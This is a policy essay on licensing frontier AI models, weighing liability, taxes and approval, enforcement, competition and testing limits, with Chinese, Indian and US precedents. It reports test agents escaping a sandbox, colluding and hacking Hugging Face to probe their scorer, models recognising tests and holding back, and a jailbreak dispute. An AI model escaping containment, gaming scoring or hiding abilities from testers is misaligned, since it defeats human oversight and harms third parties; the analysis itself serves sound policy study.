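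Companies' limited ability to pay for the harm they cause favours regulation, strongly so when the harm is catastrophic. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company cannot lose more than the $50 billion it has, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. It would refuse to spend $2 billion on a precaution that removed the risk entirely, although everyone else would be $9.5 billion better off. Insurance alone does not solve the problem. The company has little reason to buy full cover, because much of the premium would pay for harm that it could never have paid for itself. The argument does not apply to harm that a company can afford to pay for, and the largest developers can afford a great deal.

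A company may also escape a lawsuit. If a criminal uses a chatbot to plan an attack, the victims may never learn which model he used or whether it made any difference. A developer that expects to be sued only half the time has half the incentive to be careful. This also favours regulation, at least for misuse by strangers. The case is weaker when a model injures the customer using it, because the customer knows whom to sue.

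As long as only a handful of companies can train frontier models, a licensing agency's budget would be small compared with the damage it is meant to prevent. Liability would still cost less to administer, because courts act only after someone has suffered harm, whereas an agency has to examine every model, including the harmless ones.

Shavell thought that societies had, broadly, chosen sensibly between liability and direct regulation, using liability for ordinary accidents and regulation for serious hazards to health and the environment. The same AI model may create both kinds of risk, for example by giving bad tax advice and by being able to help start a pandemic, so it is sensible to use both systems. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) found that neither is generally sufficient alone, because regulators lack knowledge and companies may be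 unable to pay or may avoid a suit. A licence could set a minimum standard, while liability would give developers a reason to deal with risks that the agency had not thought of.

Developers would prefer a licence that protected them from lawsuits, and there is a respectable argument for that too. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer point out that courts make mistakes, which makes litigation unpredictable and discourages useful new products. They argue that a company that meets a safety standard set in advance should be free of liability in some situations and pay less in others. But this protection depends on a good standard. If an agency approved a dangerous model by mistake, the victims might have no claim against anyone.

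### Approval compared with taxes and damages

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) compare approval with its alternatives for AI. They imagine a single developer, many identical households and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release its model to everyone or to a limited group, and a limited release may reveal how harmful the model is. In the second, it releases the model widely or withdraws it. The developer is more optimistic about the risk than the rest of society, and nobody else can observe exactly how optimistic it is.

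Let *v* be each user's gain from the model, net of any harm to that user. Let *e* be the expected harm to each household from each user's activity, *N* the number of households, and *χ* the developer's own exposure, which is 1 if it suffers as much as one household and 0 if it suffers nothing. Ignoring the second period for now, an unregulated developer releases the model if *v* is at least *χe*, but society benefits only if *v* is at least (*N* + *χ*)*e*.

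Suppose each user of a model gains $100 but does a fiftieth of a cent of harm to each of a million households. The total harm is $200 per user, twice the gain. The developer bears at most a fiftieth of a cent of that harm, so it releases the model anyway.

Liability would solve this if everyone agreed about the risk, because a developer expecting to pay $200 in damages for a $100 product would keep it off the market. But a developer that honestly believes the harm will be a quarter as large expects to pay $50 and releases the product anyway. It learns it was wrong only after the harm is done. In the authors' view, AI is hard to regulate through liability because of this kind of disagreement.

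The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. A tax works less well during the trial, because the number of users a developer enrols at a given tax rate depends on its private beliefs. If the regulator tries to adjust the tax to those beliefs, the developer has a reason to exaggerate its fears to pay less. With approval, the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. It limits the number of users in the trial, looks at the results and then allows or forbids a full release. Guerreiro and colleagues find that approval produces the best possible outcome in their model, even when the law caps the developer's payments at its revenue, a condition under which damages fail.

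The result gives licensing only limited support. When uncertainty about the harm is low enough, the best policy is to let the developer release its model to everyone immediately. After a trial, a tax works as well as refusing approval, because the regulator can take all the revenue from a harmful model, which amounts to banning it. The main advantage of approval over a simple tax is that it lets the regulator control the size of the trial. If a release cannot be reversed, the regulator must decide whether to allow it based on what it already believes.

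The assumptions also favour the regulator. The authors measure welfare by society's beliefs, which the regulator shares, so the regulator is right by assumption whenever it disagrees with the developer. A real agency might greatly overestimate the danger and use the same power to block a good model. The authors mention that companies might capture the regulator, but they leave this out of their equations, along with competitors who might overtake a developer during its trial. They also assume that harm rises with the number of users, which makes a small trial fairly safe. That is reasonable for political misinformation but much less so for an AI agent that can attack a computer network before it has any customers.

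*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, differed in finding that neither approval nor compulsory testing was sufficient, but that compulsory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap. The 2026 version combines testing with approval and gives much more weight to disagreement about risk. In that version, damages work well if developers know much more than regulators, the two sides largely agree and courts can enforce payment. The models therefore show that approval is better when developers are too optimistic, the regulator's judgement is sound and a limited trial is both safe and informative, but not that it is better in general.

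### Evidence and security

A company that cannot sell its model until an examiner approves it has a strong reason to find convincing evidence, since each week of delay costs it revenue. *Certified Safe* presents this as a way to narrow the gap between what developers know and what the government knows. At present the government often has to ask developers for information. After the Hugging Face breach, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called on Sam Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess OpenAI's models, Scripps News reported. A licensing agency could have withheld approval of a model until it had that information.

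However, a law that required only tests and disclosure would produce much of the same evidence. Approval adds pressure to make that evidence good, because a company can't file a thin report and launch the next day, as it could under a disclosure law. But approval also gives the company a new reason to choose tests that its model will pass and to avoid searching too hard for problems.

Some developers already hold models back without being legally required to. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group access to its Claude Mythos model through Project Glasswing before any wider release. Guerreiro and colleagues cite this as an example of the trial they recommend based on their theory. This example weakens the claim that companies will test cautiously only if the law requires it, though a careful company cannot make its competitors do the same.

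One argument for requiring approval is that it could help prevent theft. Someone who steals a model's parameters can remove the safeguards, ignore the licence's limits on who may use the model and give it to anyone. Developers have a reason to protect their investment, but they do not bear the harm a thief does to other people, so they will tend to spend too little on security, especially against a foreign intelligence service. A development licence would let officials inspect the defences before there was a model to steal, whereas a fine after the theft would come too late to prevent it.

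This is a good reason to regulate security during training, but a weaker reason to require approval of models. Congress could set security standards for large data centres and let inspectors close any that failed, without anyone having to decide whether a particular model was safe enough to sell.

### When a review is worth its cost

Even if all four arguments are right, review has a price, because it delays safe models and sometimes blocks them. A simple rule compares the two sides. Review pays if

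p × d × H > C + (1 − p) × f × B

The left side is the expected harm that review prevents. *p* is the chance that a model is dangerous, *d* is the share of dangerous models the agency catches, and *H* is the harm avoided each time it catches one. On the right side, *C* is the loss from delay, *f* is the share of safe models the agency wrongly refuses, and *B* is the value of a safe model.

These numbers are invented to show how the rule works. Suppose 1 per cent of models are dangerous, the agency catches half of them, and each one it catches would have done $100 billion of harm. The expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $500 million per model reviewed. If the review takes 90 days and each day costs $2.5 million, that comes to $225 million. If the agency also wrongly refuses 2 per cent of safe models, each worth $10 billion, that adds 0.99 × 0.02 × $10 billion, or $198 million.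 The total cost is about $423 million, so review is worth having by a margin of about $77 million per model.

If only 0.5 per cent of models are dangerous, the benefit of review falls to $250 million while the cost hardly changes, so the cost exceeds the benefit. The same is true at the original 1 per cent if review takes much longer than 120 days. If it took 11 months, like a typical drug review, delay alone would cost more than $800 million. Doubling the rate of wrongful refusals to 4 per cent would also push the cost above the benefit.

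Legislators can reduce delay and wrongful refusals by hiring more examiners, setting deadlines and allowing quick appeals. They have much less control over *p* and *H*, and reasonable people disagree about both by factors of ten or a hundred. An agency that already catches half of the dangerous models can at most double the share it catches, but raising *H* from $10 billion to $1 trillion multiplies the benefit by a hundred. The table shows the chance of danger above which review is worthwhile, with the other invented figures unchanged.

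| Harm avoided per dangerous model caught | Review pays if the chance of danger exceeds |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 8.2% |
| $100 billion | 0.85% |
| $1 trillion | 0.085% |

Someone who mainly worries about fraud might choose the first row and oppose licensing, while someone who worries about an engineered pandemic might choose the last row and support licensing even if fewer than one model in a thousand is dangerous. They could agree about everything else, including how slow and clumsy the agency would be. Legislators therefore have good reason to ask which harm a licence is supposed to prevent before they write the law. There is also reason to distrust arguments that rely on *H* alone, because a large enough imagined disaster can justify reviewing almost anything.

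The figure for *d* should include only the dangerous models that would have been released if no licence were required. If the agency catches 50 per cent of dangerous models, but compulsory testing without approval would already stop 30 of every 50 it catches, the licence itself stops only 20 per cent, and its benefit in the example falls to $200 million. The rule can also understate the benefit, because it leaves out any developer that makes its model safer in expectation of a review. It also treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion, although many people would pay extra to avoid a catastrophe from which a country could not recover.

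### The breach of Hugging Face

The rule treats danger as beginning when a model goes on sale, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models caused harm during testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests of how well the models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Agents, which are copies of a model working through tasks on their own, escaped their closed test environment and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, where, according to OpenAI's technical report, they obtained passwords and other credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

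OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, to examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. They already had the answers but believed the scorer would check how they had found them. It did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

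OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led staff to agents misusing the same internal software service during a test, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The service failed on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it, and testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others. The outside researchers could not check most of this history, because OpenAI had limited their inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own response, and nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, although they state that they noted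 any removal important to their conclusions.

A deployment licence would not have covered the prototype, but a development licence probably would have, since OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its most capable. Even so, a licensing board probably would not have refused permission. OpenAI had tested the closed environment, and the agents escaped through unknown flaws in another company's software. Officials reading the plans in the spring would have had no better way to find those flaws than OpenAI did.

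The conditions attached to a licence might have done more. OpenAI has a system that monitors the reasoning its models write out as they work, but it was not running on these tests. The company later calculated that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. A licence could have made such monitoring compulsory. It could also have required OpenAI to report the events of late May and 27 June to an agency with the power to halt the tests, at least two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But someone at OpenAI would still have had to realise there was something to report, and the managers who dealt with the July failure did not understand that the agents were communicating with one another.

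Congress could require monitoring and incident reports, and give an agency power to stop a test, without licensing anyone, so the breach is better evidence for supervising development than for approving it in advance. It is also stronger evidence about *p* than about *H*. Agents can cause a loss of control inside a leading company, but the damage reported so far is far below $100 billion, and liability can usually handle damage of this kind, with an identifiable victim and a company able to pay. Liability can fail, however, if the company escapes suit. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might never have found out whom to sue.

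Licensing could even make this kind of accident more common. To show that a model is safe to release, a developer has to test what it can do with its safeguards off, which is what OpenAI was doing when its agents escaped. A law that required more of these tests would have to regulate the places where companies run them as strictly as the models they sell.

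## The case against: enforcement, competition and the regulator's knowledge

A government that licenses the training of AI models has to find out who is training them. In 2023 the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that the government would need extraordinary powers to do this. Other critics think licensing would shield the largest companies from competition, or doubt that any agency knows enough about these models to decide which are safe.

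### Developers who never apply

Someone who wants a model for criminal purposes can train one without a licence. To catch them, the government would need data centres to report any customer who used more than a set amount of computing power. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that better chips and algorithms keep reducing the amount a developer needs, so officials would have to monitor smaller and smaller customers and persuade more countries to join in. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image-recognition model to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. Falcon, one of the most capable open language models of 2023, took sixty days to train on 384 chips. At the cloud prices Kapoor and Narayanan quote, that would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, but they estimate less than $1 million because bulk buyers usually pay less. They think licensing would delay criminals by a few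 years at most.

However, almost no criminal could train a frontier model today. Hobart, the imaginary developer whose model takes 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations to train, would have to run about 58,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $1.7 billion and draw roughly 80 megawatts. Few organisations could pay for that, and none could hide that much power use from its electricity supplier. A criminal who wants such a capable model has to subscribe to one, steal one or download one, and a licence can impose conditions on the developer in each case.

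In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, suggests that volunteers could avoid the need for large data centres by pooling their gaming computers, as they already do for scientific projects such as Folding@home. To match Hobart, about 580,000 machines, each a tenth as fast as an H100, would have to run day and night for three months while exchanging updates over home internet connections. Folding@home needs much less communication because its volunteers work on separate pieces of a problem. It would also be impossible to recruit half a million volunteers in secret. For now, an agency could find the companies it needed to license without regulating personal computers.

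That will change as training gets cheaper. If algorithms improve threefold a year, Hobart's 90-day run would take about 2,100 H100s after three years and 240 after five, fewer than Falcon needed. People willing to download a model instead of training one have a much shorter wait, because open-weight models trail the frontier by months. Tom Wheeler, the former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), compares these models to pirate radio in his article for Brookings. The FCC once shut down a station run from a Brooklyn attic with a laptop and an ordinary transmitter. Wheeler expects "pirate AI" to be similarly possible because anyone can copy and alter a free model.

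Many of these models come from developers that American law does not reach. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open-weight AI. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Steven Koonin argues that no single country can limit which capabilities exist, because hundreds of institutions in dozens of countries are developing AI.

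A short delay can still be useful if people spend it preparing defences. *Open Source, After Mythos* (Thomas, 2026) recounts how Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model so that defenders could use it to find software flaws first. If they repair the flaws before criminals get a similar model, criminals will do less damage with it. Delay helps less against an engineered virus, because nobody can make a vaccine for a virus that does not yet exist. Weak enforcement therefore limits how long a licence will be useful, and against which threats, but it does not make a licence useless now.

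### Who can afford a licence

Testing a given model costs about the same whoever built it, so the expense is a greater burden for a small company. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) lists the high fixed costs of certification and continuous audits among the barriers to market entry. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, warned in September 2023 that licensing would raise costs, hurt open-source developers and "cement the market power of a few players".

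Wheeler bases his opposition on experience with the FCC, which oversees more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. Broadcasting licences carried conditions meant to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices, but he reports that the industry gradually got them weakened or removed. Companies with licences became rich because others could not compete with them, and they used the resulting political influence to protect their position.

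The FCC has to turn away some applicants for radio licences because two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place, whereas an AI agency could license every developer that passed. The FCC's approval of equipment, which Wheeler admires, is a closer comparison. Companies may not sell phones or wireless routers in the United States until an accredited body has certified them, and shoppers still have plenty to choose from. But those tests are cheap and have precise limits, and neither is true of AI tests yet.

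Drugs and medical devices are less encouraging examples. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the median cost of bringing a new drug to market is $1.141 billion, based on 63 of the 355 products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2009 and 2018. It also cites research finding that meaningful competition in novel, high-risk medical devices came only from established companies. The drug figure overstates the cost of licensing because it includes all research and development, much of which a company would have to do anyway.

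The market for medical devices that use AI has grown quickly even though manufacturers need permission to sell them. The FDA approved 64 of these devices in 2018 and 221 in 2023, and the total had reached 950 by August 2024. But most took a lighter route, which only requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The developer of the first AI model with a new and dangerous capability would be unable to use such a route, because there would be no equivalent model to compare it with.

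A 2015 White House report found that licensing an occupation reduces employment in it. Studies of health care found that quality improved when licensing began, but other evidence suggests that each further tightening of the rules improves quality by less. For AI, this is a reason to begin with a few basic requirements.

These industries are too different from AI to be used to predict how many developers a licence would keep out, but comparing the licence's cost with the other costs of entry gives a rough guide. Suppose an application costs $20 million. In 2024 that would have added at most 13 per cent to the $150 million or more needed to train a model at the 10²⁶ threshold. If training an equally capable model costs $1 million by 2028, as *Certified Safe* projects, the application would cost twenty times as much as the training. The danger to competition is therefore greatest if Congress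 designs a licence for a few giant companies and then extends it to every developer who catches up with them.

Legislators can exempt small companies. A draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress shows how an exemption might work, though it would not create a licence. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the draft covers a developer of very large models only if it has more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up spending $50 million a year would be exempt. The spending test matters because an AI company can become very capable long before it has much revenue. Guha and colleagues make a similar point about a 2023 bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham, which would license only "dominant" platforms with many users and large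 sales. OpenAI, for example, was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT.

Exempting start-ups spares them the cost of compliance but does not stop large companies from shaping the rules. Anthropic, for example, drafted a bill that it would itself have to obey. Truthout, an advocacy outlet, reports in *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* that developers might pay their own evaluators under the bill, which is still an early draft. That would be a conflict of interest. Guha and colleagues cite research linking lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state will license health occupations. Kapoor and Narayanan go further and regard the campaign for AI licensing itself as regulatory capture.

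OpenAI no longer asks for licensing, though, and it probably still would if a licence simply benefited the leading developers. Opponents of licensing also have commercial interests. IBM sells software and services for using AI models, so it benefits when the models are cheap and plentiful. Rob Thomas, who runs its software business, argues that open systems move value away from companies that "merely own the base layer" and towards those that know how to apply it.

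Krishna cites computer chips as a precedent for leaving AI models unlicensed. He wrote that the United States has never licensed the invention of chips and regulates only when, where and how people use them. But those regulations require a licence to export advanced AI chips to China, so his example supports licensing some transactions while leaving research free. By May 2026 he was willing to accept government security reviews of new models. In Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, he objected only to a "bloated bureaucracy" and thought reviews taking a few days or weeks would serve everybody well. Licensing that quickly would remove much of the delay smaller companies fear, but it would leave little time for testing.

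The competition objection is decisive against a licence that every developer must pay for, but much weaker against one that covers only companies already spending a billion dollars a year.

### Who would hold the full models

Howard fears that licensing would concentrate political power as well as markets. He argues that a general-purpose model, like a computer, can do almost anything, so its developer cannot guarantee that people will use it harmlessly. A company could satisfy a licensing board only by keeping the model on its own servers and offering the public a restricted service. People inside the company could still fine-tune the full model, study its parameters and use it to build a better one.

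If AI becomes as powerful as its developers expect, those insiders would have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the government meant to supervise them. Criminals would try to steal the models, and ambitious people would seek jobs at the companies or seats on the licensing board. Howard thinks the board might become the most powerful group in the world. If AI progress stalls instead, he expects that a licence would merely be unnecessary and perhaps lead to some regulatory capture.

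Kapoor and Narayanan add that dependence on a few models would spread each model's faults more widely. A security flaw in a model exposes every application built on it. If many employers screen applicants with the same model and it makes an error about a candidate, all of them may reject that candidate instead of just one.

Much of this concentration already exists without licensing. The Manhattan Institute notes that the leading American laboratories do not publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, in which a competitor trains a smaller model to copy a better one. Licensing would make the concentration harder to undo, since a company would need permission to publish a frontier model.

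Howard's remedy is also risky. He would let everyone have the most powerful models, arguing that most people are not malicious and that many experts would use the models to find and counter threats. Open-source software is some evidence for this, because thousands of programmers can look for the same flaw and anyone can install the fix. But a single attacker might succeed with an engineered virus, however many well-meaning scientists had the same model.

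Howard would regulate the use of models in risky settings and secure dangerous equipment such as DNA printers, rather than control the models themselves. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) also recommends regulating uses and effects, with technical thresholds only as an occasional aid. Howard argues that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, before any customer was involved. Howard could reply that testing is a use, but then rules about use would have to cover what developers do in their own laboratories, which is what a development licence is meant to control.

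Open-weight release is the hardest case for a licensing board. The board's approval would be effectively final, so it would have to consider every version of the model that users might make. A user with modest resources can often fine-tune away the safeguards. Howard points out that an open-weight model could not offer the guarantees of a licensed closed model even if the two were identical. A strict safety standard would therefore amount to a ban on publishing the weights of frontier models.

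Some people told Axios in 2023 that licensing would hurt open models first, because a licence needs a single holder who controls the model, and open models have no such holder. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which published its own models, said the company could be transparent about a model's performance but could not know exactly how other people would use it.

A board could delay approval of open-weight models until similar models were already free to download and another would add little danger. American open-weight models would then always trail the frontier, but developers could still publish them. The Manhattan Institute proposes a related bargain in which laboratories would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations, and in return could cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law. It admits that few models may be both good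 enough to compete with China's and safe enough to publish.

To make such a decision, the board would need evidence from experts who had tried to remove the model's safeguards and then measured what it could do. Even if Hobart had offered the model through its own servers for a year without serious misuse, that record would show only how people behave when Hobart can check their identity and block their requests, which it could not do with an open-weight model.

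Thomas's worry that a few companies will monopolise the understanding of these systems is easier to address, because a licence could require developers to give outside researchers full access. That would not satisfy Howard, who worries about who can use the models. The concentration objection defeats a licence that permanently closes off frontier models, but a temporary restriction on a few demonstrably dangerous models is easier to defend.

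### What tests can tell a licensing board

Guha and colleagues doubt that anyone can design a test for frontier models equivalent to a crash test for cars. Safety officials can crash a new car in a laboratory because they know roughly how cars crash on the road, but nobody knows all the uses that people will find for a frontier model. Researchers call such models "taskless" because their developers do not build them for any particular job. The FDA has begun to let makers of AI medical devices agree some later updates in advance, but the agreement does not cover new settings or new groups of patients, and customers try frontier models in new settings every day.

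It is hard to require tests before people agree on what to measure. New York City had this problem with bias in AI hiring tools, a far narrower subject than whether a frontier model is safe. Its law on bias audits was due to take effect in January 2023, but the city delayed enforcement twice after many companies asked what the audits had to cover. The final rule, in April, named specific measures, but people still disagreed about its details.

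Some requirements are easier to check than others. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) used two checklists for public buyers of AI to distinguish what experts could already verify from what would need better techniques or help from other disciplines. For a frontier licence, an inspector can check whether a company encrypts its model's parameters, and testers can measure how well the model answers questions about viruses. Establishing that the model will behave well with millions of users is much harder.

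A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a nerve agent. A poor result is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, the testers may have asked in the wrong way, or the model may have held back. Even if the model isn't holding back, a clean record doesn't rule out rare dangerous behaviour. Suppose testers hold 10,000 conversations with a model and see nothing dangerous. If its true rate of dangerous behaviour were 3 in 10,000, they would still have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none, because 0.9997 multiplied by itself 10,000 times is about 0.05. They can therefore rule out only rates above 3 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day could still have 30,000 dangerous ones each day.

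This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does with customers. Since 2025 developers have reported that their models sometimes recognise a test and mention it in their written reasoning. Suppose the model in the example recognises 80 per cent of the tests and always behaves well in those. The testers can then learn about ordinary use only from the other 2,000 conversations, and the lowest rate they can rule out rises to 15 in 10,000, or 150,000 conversations a day. If the model recognises every test, they learn nothing about how it behaves with customers.

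Testers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by copying real customers' requests. They can also fine-tune the model on a dangerous task, which makes it harder for the model to hide what it can do. Fine-tuning improves tests of ability more than tests of behaviour, because it cannot show how a model will behave when it detects no oversight.

A licensing board therefore has better grounds for refusing a model than for approving one. If testers find a dangerous ability, the board can demand safeguards or withhold permission. If they find nothing, the board can certify only that the testers used certain methods and found no danger. It should still require monitoring and incident reports in case the testers missed something. If people took a licence as proof of safety, it could do harm, because customers would take fewer precautions and the developer might use it as a defence in court.

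Weak evidence is a bigger problem for licensing than for audits, voluntary testing or lawsuits, though all of them depend on these imperfect tests. An auditor can report that the evidence is unclear, and a court can wait until harm has occurred, but a licensing board has to grant or refuse a licence while it is still unsure.

Some of the problem is staffing, which money can help with. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief based on work by Guha and colleagues, warns that creating an agency and its standards would take months if not years. Guha and colleagues also doubt that the government could hire and keep enough technical experts. They suggest starting with regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out products under supervision and officials learn about the technology before ruling on it. Financial regulators have used sandboxes to improve their rules.

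An agency can also save time by asking for less evidence. Guha and colleagues cite researchers who think the FDA may have sped up its drug reviews partly by relying on weaker evidence. An AI board that promised Krishna an answer within weeks would be tempted to do the same.

The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma (2025) agrees that the government lacks the expertise, and proposes licensing the engineers instead of the models. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products, and their profession would write its own standards and discipline its members. An engineer who could lose a licence would have a reason to refuse a reckless order. But the profession would have no better tests than a government agency, and the evidence on occupational licensing suggests that requiring a licence might keep out capable people.

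### When one repair undermines another

Each objection has a remedy, but remedying one problem can worsen another. If only a handful of companies need a licence, start-ups avoid the cost and the agency can easily find everyone it regulates. But those companies would hold all the licensed models, as Howard fears, and supply most of the agency's expertise. More thorough tests would improve the board's decisions but add delay and expense. Frequent open-weight releases would spread power more widely, but the board could not undo a mistaken release.

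The licensing design least vulnerable to these objections is therefore narrow and temporary. It would apply to the largest developers, name the capabilities that justify refusing a licence, and allow a model's release once other models had made restricting it pointless. Such a licence might also survive a constitutional challenge, since *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment does not rule out regulation of AI models.

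The strongest objection to licensing is that no tests yet exist that can show a frontier model is safe in general, so even a well-staffed board could not certify it. A board could still refuse a licence to a model in which testers had found a particular danger, but Congress could give an agency the power to stop such a model without making every developer wait for approval. Supporters of licensing therefore need to show that it would let the agency find dangers before release that it would otherwise find too late.

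## Where governments have controlled releases, and what US law allows

Since August 2023, China has required companies to get approval before they open generative AI services to the public. India announced a similar requirement in March 2024 and dropped it two weeks later. The United States had no licensing law in June 2026, but its government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two new models. The company spent eighteen days negotiating their full return.

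### China's approval of public services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Before a company offers the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people, it must carry out a security assessment and file the details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice this covers almost any public chatbot. A company cannot launch until the regulator accepts the file, so the procedure works as a deployment licence, although officials call it "filing". Training needs no permission, and the measures exempt developers that do not offer a service to the Chinese public. A Chinese equivalent of Hobart, the imaginary developer, could therefore train a model and use it internally for years without filing anything.

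The company does much of the testing itself, following a standard that a government committee issued in February 2024. Staff check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and 96 per cent must be acceptable. They also write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, ethnic discrimination and copyright infringement. When they put 1,000 of these to the service, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions on a forbidden list and no more than 5 per cent of those on a permitted list. The regulator's provincial office reviews the results before the national office decides. A business that only builds on an approved model can use a lighter registration procedure.

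These pass marks suit the harm that Chinese officials mainly worry about, which is unlawful or politically unwelcome content. A service can pass with 100 bad answers in 1,000, and keyword filters may catch many of those. But a model that gave usable help with engineering a virus one time in ten would be disastrous.

The regulator had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025, and the total has grown since. It accepted 44 of them in the first three months of 2025, about one every two days, which is far more often than American companies release frontier models. An agency can evidently handle many applications if it asks for standard tests and leaves most of the work to the applicants.

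There is little evidence on waiting times because the regulator publishes the services it accepts, but not how long they waited or how many it rejected. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August. The review took less than those five and a half months, since the rules came into force only sixteen days before the public opening. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that his firm failed the first time, for unclear reasons, and that the whole process took months.

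### India's two-week requirement

On 1 March 2024 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indian users any AI model that was unreliable or still being tested. Platforms had fifteen days to report what they had done to comply. Ministers had recently objected to an answer that Google's Gemini gave about the prime minister, Narendra Modi.

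The ministry set no test for a model to pass and no deadline for its decisions. It also left unclear which companies had to apply. Start-up founders protested, and on 4 March the junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the advisory was meant for large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March the ministry issued a new advisory without the permission requirement. Instead, it asked platforms to label unreliable models and warn users that the answers might be wrong.

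Two weeks is too short to learn whether requiring permission would have made Indian users safer. The episode is better evidence that when a government requires permission before deciding who must apply and what they must prove, even companies willing to comply have a reason to oppose the requirement.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, forbade Anthropic to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence from his department. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs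 on top AI models* (2026).

The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not explain what such users could do with them. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model to ignore its safeguards.

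The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak could produce a working cyber weapon. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after it refused. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports both this account and Anthropic's view that the method had revealed a few minor software flaws, all already known.

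Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to older and weaker models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, and every model it tried could write equivalent code. If so, the suspension removed very little danger, because anyone could have got the same help from other models. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But it also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that Anthropic's safeguards were extremely strong.

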